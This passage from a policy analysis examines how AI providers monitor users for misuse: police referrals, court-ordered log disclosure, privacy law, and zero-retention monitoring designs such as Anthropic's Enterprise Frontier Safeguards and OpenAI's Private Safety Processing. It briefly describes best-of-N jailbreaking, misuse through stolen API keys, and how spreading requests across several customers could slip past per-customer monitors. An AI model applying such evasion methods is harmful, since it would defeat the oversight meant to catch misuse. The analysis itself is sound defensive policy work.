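2. Trained staff read the flagged messages, the conversation around them and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
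3. A small share of cases gets a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

Each stage uses more context than the one before, and from the second stage on, people read what the user wrote. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a police report. By the time a user learns of a report, appealing to OpenAI would probably help little.

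OpenAI reported users to the authorities more than 200 times from July to September 2026, but did not disclose which countries the reports went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February (OpenAI, 2026, *An update on our mental health-related work*), so 200 referrals would be about one for every 4.5 million weekly users.

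OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son, so his detention must have begun in June, before the quarter the figure covers.

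The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal, because a man who writes about killing someone after a chatbot invites him to continue a story is in a different position from one who raises the subject himself.

Anthropic also reports users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the arrest of a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company decided that the threat was credible and told the police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a serious felony. The sheriff said she admitted to using Claude like a "diary". Little is known about Anthropic's threshold beyond the word "credible",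 including how specific a plan must be and how a reviewer checks it.

### Nine attackers and 10,000 other people

If 10 of a service's 100 million users were planning an attack, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would find nine of them. It would also flag about 10,000 other users, or about 1,100 for each planner it found, so sending the police to everyone it flagged would be indefensible.

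Staff can narrow the list by looking at more context. The table shows hypothetical cases in which they mistakenly clear one of the nine attackers and clear different numbers of the other people.

| Harmless people cleared by review | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 90% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 99% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
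| 99.9% | 8 | 10 | 44% |

A report can be worth making even if it is probably wrong, because a massacre is so much worse than a needless visit. Suppose we would accept 100 needless visits to prevent one massacre, and that visiting a real attacker prevents the massacre half the time. We should then accept up to 50 needless visits for each attacker reported, so the review has to clear at least 96% of the harmless people. If we would accept only ten needless visits per massacre prevented, the review has to clear 99.6%. How many we should accept depends on what the police do, because a phone call from a trained officer is much easier to justify than an armed search.

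Clearing 96% is hard because the 10,000 are not typical users. They include crime novelists, students writing about school shootings, furious ex-employees, and people frightened by violent thoughts they don't want to act on. Many of them will have asked about weapons or past attacks more than once, so a long history of such questions won't help much in distinguishing them from the nine. Security professionals cause the same problem for a hacking filter.

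The example also counts only people planning a mass attack. If 1,000 of the 100 million users were planning to kill someone, including a partner or relative, the same detector would find 900 of them and flag about 10,000 others. Before anyone reviewed them, about 8% of its flags would be right. Both cases OpenAI linked to involve danger to particular people, so its referrals may be right much more often than the flags in this example. To know, OpenAI would need the police to tell it what they found.

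### Signs that someone is preparing an attack

Threat assessment, the practice of judging whether someone is moving towards violence, developed partly from the US Secret Service's work protecting presidents. Its practitioners distinguish between making a threat and posing one. In a 2002 study of 37 school attacks, the Secret Service and the US Department of Education found that only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their targets beforehand. A filter that looks for explicit threats would miss most people like these attackers, while flagging many people who are only venting. But in 81% of the attacks, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning it. Researchers call telling a third party "leakage", and telling a chatbot may be a new form of it.

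Assessors give a lot of weight to preparation, such as getting a weapon, studying a building or choosing a date. Preparation often lasts long enough to be noticed. A 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters found that 77% had spent a week or more planning.

The psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues developed guidelines for schools in Virginia that separate transient threats from substantive ones. A transient threat is a joke or a flash of anger that the student soon takes back. A substantive threat reflects a lasting intention to hurt someone, and its signs include a specific victim, a detailed plan or efforts to get a weapon. When 35 schools tried the guidelines, staff resolved about 70% of 188 threats as transient. They could do this partly because they could interview the student and witnesses, which an AI provider can't do.

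The two studies of attackers were retrospective and had no comparison group of people who had talked about violence but never acted. They therefore show how often attackers display a warning sign but not how often harmless people do, which is the most important figure for detecting attackers when they are rare.

| Sign | What an AI provider might see | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A particular target | A name or place that the user types | The person, school or workplace |
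| Preparation | Questions about a building's layout or someone's routine | Family, shops, police |
| Access to weapons | The user's own claim, or a photo | Family, or police with gun records |
| Fixation on past attackers | Repeated questions over weeks | Friends, other online services |
| Despair or a recent loss | Often a great deal, if the user confides | Family, doctors |

A provider may know more than anyone else about the last two signs, but both are common among people who never hurt anybody. Weapons and preparation are stronger evidence, but they mostly exist outside the conversation. Sometimes a user reveals them, as Darren Zhou did when he used ChatGPT to plan his former girlfriend's murder.

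Checking whether the target is real can also help a reviewer tell a plan from fiction. A novelist's character may have a rifle, a date and a map of the school, but the school is often invented. The check takes a minute and reveals nothing more about the user. It isn't reliable, since some novels are set in real schools and an attacker can leave out the name, but it is a better first step than reading two years of the user's conversations.

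### Responses short of calling the police

OpenAI announced further measures on 30 October 2026. When someone's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious about giving information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). It will also be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account. The company said the measures would begin rolling out within weeks.

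This is a sensible use of weak evidence. In the example above, 10,000 harmless people would get vaguer answers about weapons for a while, and most of them would never notice. The benefit is also smaller, because an attacker can look for the same information elsewhere. OpenAI has not defined the warning signs and acknowledges that it is still working out how to recognise them reliably.

Some of the new limits don't depend on a user's history. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. People will still be able to ask how the attacks affected victims and how to spot warning signs, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Historians and journalists will get less detail too, but OpenAI won't have to judge whether anyone is suspicious to apply this rule. Users whom OpenAI predicts to be under 18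 will also get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing suggests they are violent.

Ending a chat is riskier, because someone who tells ChatGPT that they are afraid of what they might do to their brother is asking for help, and an automatic cut-off could leave them alone at a dangerous moment. OpenAI says it is designing these interventions with mental health and violence prevention experts. The risk will depend especially on whether the user gets a crisis line or a person to talk to before the chat closes.

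A provider can also contact someone close to the user, such as a parent. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on similar alerts for paused accounts. A parent can look in the teenager's bedroom, lock away a gun or ask what is wrong. But some teenagers write about violence because a parent is hurting them, and an alert could put them in more danger.

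### The duty to warn

The best-known legal precedent for a duty to warn comes from therapy. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he later killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

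The Tumbler Ridge families similarly argue that OpenAI's staff had read alarming conversations that the people at the school had no way of knowing about. I find this argument strongest once a human has reviewed a case, because the company then knows something specific about one person instead of guessing about 100 million.

A provider is still in a different position from a therapist, who has met the patient, can ask questions and usually knows whether the patient tends to exaggerate. The provider's reviewer has text from a stranger, who may be lying, joking or writing a screenplay. Tarasoff's killer had also made clear whom he meant to kill, whereas some users who talk about violence never identify a victim. The police received a report in that case, but it did not prevent her death.

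Police visits can be deadly. In 2017 an officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch, who was unarmed, after a hoax caller reported a killing at his address. Officers told that someone is planning a massacre will also expect a gunman. The danger is greater if the person is suicidal, confused or too frightened to follow orders. Even without violence, a report can lead to weeks in jail, as in Brazil, or to a felony charge over something the user considered a diary entry.

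Reporting can also discourage people from talking. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims had increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Comparisons between states can't rule out every other cause, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but the result is a good reason not to assume that more reporting reduces violence.

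AI users can avoid being reported more easily than patients can, because they can run a downloadable model on their own computer, where no company reads the conversation. Someone with a serious plan for violence has the most reason to switch. If many such people do, a growing share of those whom providers report will be distressed, impulsive or unaware that anyone is reading.

Lawsuits could make this worse if companies must pay damages for missed attacks but not for needless police visits. Companies would then report too many people, much as banks drop customers who might be launderers. A better rule would require a report when a human reviewer finds a real target and evidence of preparation or access to weapons. In weaker cases, the AI would answer cautiously and offer help. The rule would also require providers to count their mistakes. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety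 Report in early 2027, but has not committed to including how many of its referrals turned out to be wrong.

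## What stored conversations expose people to

A provider can choose whether to report a user to the police, but it has much less control over who else gets a user's conversations once it has stored them. The best-documented example is the copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, which other news organisations later joined. The newspapers wanted to know whether people were using ChatGPT to read their articles without paying, and the evidence was in the conversations of people who had no part in the dispute.

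### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. The newspapers suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete the evidence. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set deleted chats aside or anonymise them. On 13 May, she ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

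OpenAI (2025) objected that the newspapers had no evidence for their suspicion and that compliance would take months of engineering. District judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June, so deletion remained suspended for millions of users. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some of them would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

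The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most developers who build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the Enterprise and Edu plans as exempt, as well as developers with zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after processing them. The exemptions depended on the customer's contract, not on how sensitive the chats were, so the order covered someone describing an illness on a free account but not a company discussing its holiday rota on an Enterprise plan.

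OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to websites the newspapers had identified, wherever the users were. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data.

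### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers also wanted chats that OpenAI had kept without being ordered to. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to OpenAI (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024. It left out deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, so it did not include the chats OpenAI had saved under the May order.

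OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. The newspapers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She later explained that the other conversations could be relevant to OpenAI's defence, since they showed what else people used ChatGPT for. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) says she relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting use of the data. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

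Ten days later, Wang called OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them more sparingly, Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied with the order to produce the sample. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations, which the company had only recently discovered, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*.

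OpenAI had its own reason to resist, because the logs could help the newspapers win. It had also chosen to keep tens of billions of conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much. Both points are fair, but they don't help the users, who had no chance to object.

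### Why removing names may not be enough

OpenAI's process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. OpenAI (2025) told the court that the process does not remove private details that identify nobody by themselves, such as a user's finances or immigration status.

Several such details together can still identify someone. Suppose a user mentions that they live in a town of 50,000, work as a nurse, divorced in the past year and have a child with coeliac disease. If one resident in 100 is a nurse, 500 people remain. If one in 50 of those divorced in the past year, ten remain, and if one in 20 of those has a child with the disease, probably only the user fits. A long conversation may contain dozens of such details. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has said that the logs often exceed 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords.

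In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from hers. With language models, this kind of detective work now takes little effort. In a 2023 study, Robin Staab and colleagues had models guess personal attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts, and the best model was right about 85% of the time.

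AOL had grouped each person's searches under a number, which made people easier to identify. The court's random sample of 20 million conversations is safer in this respect. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, a user who had written 1,000 of them would have about one in the sample. A safety log that keeps each account's conversations together, as a stateful monitor or an account risk rating may require, is more like AOL's file.

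### Warrants, breaches and staff

The police can demand conversations too. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. Agents were investigating the operator of child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about some harmless ChatGPT prompts. They used the warrant to seek data from OpenAI on the account behind those prompts, including its other conversations and payment details. Forbes also reported that OpenAI had received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information about 132 accounts. The numbers have probably grown since then, but such requests affect far fewer people than the copyright orders did.

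Police could also ask for everyone who had typed a certain question. They have already done this with Google searches, and in 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court let prosecutors use the results in a case about a fatal arson. OpenAI told the court in the copyright case that it compresses old chats and must unpack them before searching, which would make such a request slow and expensive. The newspapers now dispute OpenAI's account of how well it can search its logs, and in July 2026 they asked the judge to punish it, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Either way, a log built for safety monitoring has to be easy to search by topic and account, which would also make it easier to identify everyone who had asked about a given subject.

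Conversations can also be exposed by accident. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found an unprotected database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. Later that year OpenAI removed a feature that let people make shared chats searchable, after strangers found some that appeared to contain confessions and trade secrets (Field, 2025). Those users had ticked a box to make their chats searchable, but some evidently did not realise what that meant.

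Employees are a risk even if nobody breaks in. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia. He had looked up the personal details of the Saudi government's critics. An AI company's safety reviewers may see much more than a phone number, and a government like Saudi Arabia's would value a list of accounts flagged for political violence.

### What European law requires of a risk rating

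The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to an account risk rating even if the provider has deleted the conversations it was based on, because the rating is still information about a person. The GDPR allows such ratings within limits.

**Purpose limitation** means that a provider has to state why it collects data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. Rating accounts to prevent misuse can meet this requirement if users know about it, but using the same rating to set subscription prices almost certainly would not. Under the law, compatibility depends partly on the setting in which people gave the information and what the new use could do to them, an approach similar to contextual integrity.

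Under the data minimisation rule, the provider may hold only what it needs. A score, a date and a short reason, without the full chats, might be enough to decide which limits apply to an account. But if a user appeals, both the user and the employee who hears the appeal need the evidence. A sensible compromise would be to keep only the flagged passages, and only until the deadline for appeals passes.

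The GDPR sets no fixed storage period, but a provider has to justify the one it chooses. A rating that never expires would be hard to defend, particularly if it rests on one ambiguous question from two years ago. A provider could give old suspicion less weight over time, as the Belgian card-fraud detector did.

The provider also needs a legal basis, most likely "legitimate interests", which requires a real interest, processing that is necessary to serve it, and a fair balance against the user's rights. The GDPR names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, and stopping serious misuse is a comparable aim. The necessity test is harder to pass if a better text filter would be enough. Users can object to the processing, and the provider must then show compelling grounds to continue. For information about health, religion, politics or sexuality, which people often discuss with chatbots, legitimate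 interests are not enough, and the provider also needs a separate exception.

Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the outcome. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber had breached the rule when it dismissed drivers for suspected fraud, because the human review was little more than symbolic. A provider whose staff approve every ban the software suggests may have the same problem.

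Article 22 less clearly covers moving an account to stricter limits, though the effect may well be significant for a penetration tester who loses work as a result.

### American law

The United States has no comparable general privacy law. Its Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that carry or store the public's messages may disclose them. The police can get basic account details with a subpoena, but in practice they need a warrant for the contents of messages. The Act also lets a company disclose information voluntarily in an emergency that threatens someone's life, which matters for reports like those in the previous section.

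Congress wrote the Act for email and rented computer storage, and how it applies to chatbots is unsettled. One part protects material that a company stores or processes for a customer, but only if the company has no authority to access the contents to provide other services. That part may not cover a provider whose terms let it use conversations for training, and someone seeking the logs could argue that it doesn't cover a provider that monitors conversations for safety either.

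The Constitution's protection is uncertain too. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the numbers they dial, because they have given that information to a company. In 2018 it made an exception for a week or more of phone location records, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life. There is a good argument for extending the exception to a year of conversations about illness, money and marriage, which reveals at least as much. The argument against extending it is that people choose what to type, whereas phones send their location automatically.

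Some judges have stressed that users choose to share their conversations with a provider. In a case about whether a defendant's exchanges with Claude were privileged, as talks with a lawyer can be, Judge Jed Rakoff noted that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose user data to third parties, including regulators. He wrote that AI users "do not have substantial privacy interests" in what they voluntarily tell a provider, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The ruling did not decide when the police need a warrant, but it suggests that a provider weakens its users' claim to privacy by honestly warning them about disclosure.

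### Whether people hold back

People may avoid legitimate questions if they think someone is watching. In a 2016 study, Jonathon Penney examined page views for 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising until June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence. Views then dropped immediately, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the measure, and kept falling. Penney's comparison groups of other articles did not show the same pattern.

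The main weakness of this method is that other events at about the same time could have caused the change. For example, interest in terrorism would have faded anyway in the months after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. The articles' readers were also spread around the world, and Penney could not ask them why they stayed away. The comparison groups help only if their readers respond to the news in the same way. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller fall in Google searches for sensitive terms across many countries, which makes a real effect more likely but leaves its size uncertain.

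There is less evidence about chatbots. OpenAI told the court that people use ChatGPT more freely when they control what it keeps, which is plausible but hard to measure. In a 2025 study, Jabari Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that the law protected these conversations as it protects what they tell a therapist. People who believe this hold little back, so the absence of a chilling effect may mean that users don't understand the risk. If they learn about it from news of an arrest or a leak, they may suddenly start holding back, and those who do may include some of the people who most need help.

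### What the providers' safeguards would prevent

Providers reply that they delete data quickly, record who views it and let only a few trained people see it. These measures reduce different risks.

| Risk | Short retention | Logged access | Restricted review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order to keep data | Limits only what exists when the order arrives | No effect | No effect |
| Warrant, subpoena or order to hand over data | Prevents disclosure of anything already deleted | No effect | No effect |
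| Breach | Less to steal | Helps to show what was taken | Fewer staff logins to steal |
| Snooping by staff | Less to see | Deters it and helps to catch it | Fewer people able to do it |
| New uses inside the company | Less history to reuse | Helps only if someone checks the reasons | Helps unless managers widen access |

Short retention reduces exposure the most. Someone who has ten conversations a day has 300 on file under a 30-day limit and 7,300 after two years without a limit. But a 30-day limit would not have prevented the May 2025 preservation order, since OpenAI already normally deleted conversations within 30 days. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had none of their conversations to preserve. Deleting conversations also does little to protect a user if the provider keeps their risk rating.

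Deleting data sooner makes some misuse harder to catch. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic has announced that it will keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because it considers this essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. The company expects this to be unpopular with customers who are used to having no data kept.

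## Keeping logs for misuse detection under zero data retention

Banks, hospitals and law firms often buy AI services only with zero data retention, because laws or contracts limit who may hold their clients' information. This kept their conversations out of the copyright case, but it prevents the provider from comparing a request with earlier ones. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on whether they could safely offer their most capable models with zero retention.

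### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began keeping all of their prompts and responses for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker rephrases the same forbidden request hundreds of times, because the model may answer one version even if it refuses the rest. The rule also applies to later models of similar ability, but older Claude models kept their previous terms. A company could turn retention on for one workspace and leave it off in the others.

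By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. If software flags one, an approved reviewer may open it, and the access is recorded in a log that the reviewer cannot alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

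Many companies use Claude through Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud company, AWS. At first, AWS required these companies to let it share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, which upset teams that had chosen Bedrock to keep their data inside AWS. AWS has since stopped sharing this data. Its own staff now do the human review that Anthropic requires, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

AWS has a narrower rule for most OpenAI models, keeping only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. This exposes far fewer conversations, but it can also discard the evidence needed to link an attack's steps, such as a plain question about listing a server's accounts, which might never be flagged. Suppose an attack takes ten requests and the classifier independently has a 20% chance of flagging each one. The log would contain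 two of them on average, and none in about 11% of attacks.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of Anthropic's rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, and the ARC Prize Foundation would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its secret questions. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules.

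### Two plans for private monitoring

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's approach. On 19 August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The company agreed with Anthropic that some risks are visible only over time. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A penetration tester might ask the same questions for legitimate reasons.

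In September Anthropic announced a similar plan, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). As Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes it, the customer can store its data in its own cloud account. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and send flags to the customer. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, said that only their own staff could review flags, because strict rules govern who may see material such as legal advice or drug-safety reports.

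Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this exemption to a customer's internal business applications and allows Anthropic to withdraw it. On Bedrock, the exemption ends on 31 December 2026. Anthropic has therefore served some customers for several months without the logs it had called essential. It may consider these companies unlikely to misuse the model, and its filters still check each request. But thieves have good reason to steal these companies' credentials.

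*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta in late November. EFS works on Anthropic's platform, AWS and Google Cloud, and Anthropic says support for Microsoft's cloud is coming soon.

OpenAI planned to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a technical white paper that month, but it is unclear whether the paper has appeared or how many customers now have the system. On 25 November, OpenAI began testing a companion feature, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers. The feature is meant to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI's staff even while the model is processing them. It is still an alpha version with no date for general release, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026).

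### One prompt in three systems

Suppose an administrator at a bank asks a model how to list the accounts on a server. In all three systems, automated filters check the request in isolation. The table shows what happens to the prompt next.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the bank's own cloud account | On the bank's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form |
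| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider; eligible customers can add their own | The bank | The bank |
| What reads it later | Automated monitors during the 30 days, then a person if they flag it | Automated monitors run by Anthropic or the cloud provider, over a rolling window | OpenAI's automated monitors, across related conversations |
| What alert results | An internal flag that can lead a reviewer to the prompt | A "Safety Case" with no prompts or responses | A full alert for the bank, and a safety signal for OpenAI |
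| Who sees the alert | Approved reviewers at Anthropic, or at AWS for Bedrock | The bank's security team | The bank and OpenAI |
| How the bank can appeal | No specific route published | No specific route published | By choosing to send OpenAI relevant information |

The EFS column applies to a bank that has turned on all the options. Anthropic offers customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a bank that doesn't turn on fully automated review may still have an outsider read its flagged prompts. Reports also differ on how long the bank must keep its log. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says the 30-day requirement remains, whereas The Stack reports that customers can apply their own retention policies.

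"Zero data retention" is a slightly misleading name for the two newer systems, because they still keep a log of the conversations and change only where it is stored or who holds its keys. Under the old arrangement, a bank that kept no records of its own had no prompts that a thief could steal or a court could demand. Now it may have weeks of them. Its managers can also decide who reads them, so an employee who asked the model about a medical condition or a dispute with a supervisor may have less privacy from the employer than before. As with workplace email, the employer gives consent and the employee may have little say.

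Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as suspected child sexual abuse for staff to review, because the law requires it to report apparent abuse material. AWS may also store, review and report such images.

None of this protects people with ordinary consumer accounts. OpenAI does not offer zero data retention on its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Anthropic already keeps conversations from its consumer plans. A doctor who asks about a patient through a hospital's system may therefore get much stronger privacy protection than the patient who asks about the same illness through a personal account.

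### What a customer can check

Software has to decrypt a prompt to check it for misuse. If the bank holds the keys, it can keep the provider's employees from reading the prompt, but it must still let the provider's monitor read it. The bank can later withdraw the monitor's access to stored prompts, and it can use its own audit log to see each time they were opened. But the model also has to read the prompt before it reaches the bank's storage. Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, but the bank has to trust that claim.

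Confidential computing could let customers check part of that promise. Servers normally encrypt data on disk and on the network but decrypt it in memory to work on it, and an administrator with enough access could copy it there. Confidential computing runs the program in a protected area of the processor and encrypts the memory it uses, so other software on the machine cannot read it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains that this can also stop whoever runs the server from copying the AI model. It could similarly protect a misuse detector running in a customer's cloud, which an attacker might otherwise study to learn how to avoid detection.

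The customer also needs to know which program is running in the protected area. It can find out through remote attestation, which typically works as follows:

1. As the program loads, the processor calculates a short fingerprint of its code. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key tied to the chip.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
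4. If both are correct, the customer's computer encrypts the prompt so that only the protected program can open it.

Private Inference uses confidential computing with attestation, according to Faisal. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Tetali argues that the same tools can support strong safety checks. OpenAI did not explain in its August post whether Private Safety Processing would use those tools.

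A correct fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show what the program does. To know that a monitor sends out only the type and severity of suspected misuse, the bank would need to inspect the monitor's code or rely on an auditor who had. Apple offers a partial model by publishing the software that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle AI requests from iPhones. A phone sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running a published version. In September, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

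The hardware's protections can also be broken. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on a server's memory and extract secret keys, including some used for attestation. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which data centre staff may have. Confidential computing still makes spying much harder, because an employee would have to tamper with a machine instead of searching a database.

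The small size of a safety signal also protects privacy. If each signal specified one of ten types of misuse and one of four levels of severity, there would be 40 possible signals, each carrying at most $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits of information, about enough to encode one letter of a prompt. A signal that mistakenly linked a drug company to biological weapons could still seriously harm that company. The provider could also widen its definition of misuse later, a risk critics saw in Apple's photo-scanning plan. Neither company had disclosed its specific criteria by September.

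### Stolen company credentials

Software usually connects to an AI service with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Employees sometimes publish a key by accident in shared code, and malware can copy one from a computer. Requests made with the stolen key then appear to come from a respectable company. Anthropic has seen such misuse and says it is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

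Suppose a law firm's key has been used to summarise contracts during office hours for a year, and one night someone uses it to request hundreds of pieces of attack code. A filter that keeps no record of requests might refuse the worst of them, but a monitor with a log could also detect that the key's use had changed. EFS is well suited to this case because the alert goes to the firm, which can ask its staff whether they made the requests and can replace the key.

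However, the provider could notice much of the evidence in this example, such as the unusual hour, the volume or an unfamiliar internet address, from metadata alone, without storing prompts. The content of the prompts matters more when a thief imitates the firm's normal hours and volume. But content can also mislead, since the firm's requests would change in much the same way if it opened a cybersecurity practice.

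A thief who takes over an administrator's cloud account is more dangerous than one who has only an API key, because the account may let the thief read the stored prompts, delete them or stop the monitor from opening them. A monitor could treat missing records as a warning sign, but it is unclear from Anthropic's public descriptions of EFS whether it does.

### An attack spread over several customers

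EFS and Private Safety Processing should be able to connect requests that one customer's employees make in different sessions. It is less clear whether they can connect an attacker's requests from accounts at several companies. Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor can do this because it compares traffic from every account. If each customer holds its own log, some process still has to combine the evidence from those logs.

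In the earlier example, five requests that each score 0.5 together trigger a review. If the attacker sends one through each of five companies, no company's log totals more than 0.5, which is below the threshold of 2. OpenAI could count the safety signals it receives from different customers, but these requests would be too mild to produce any.

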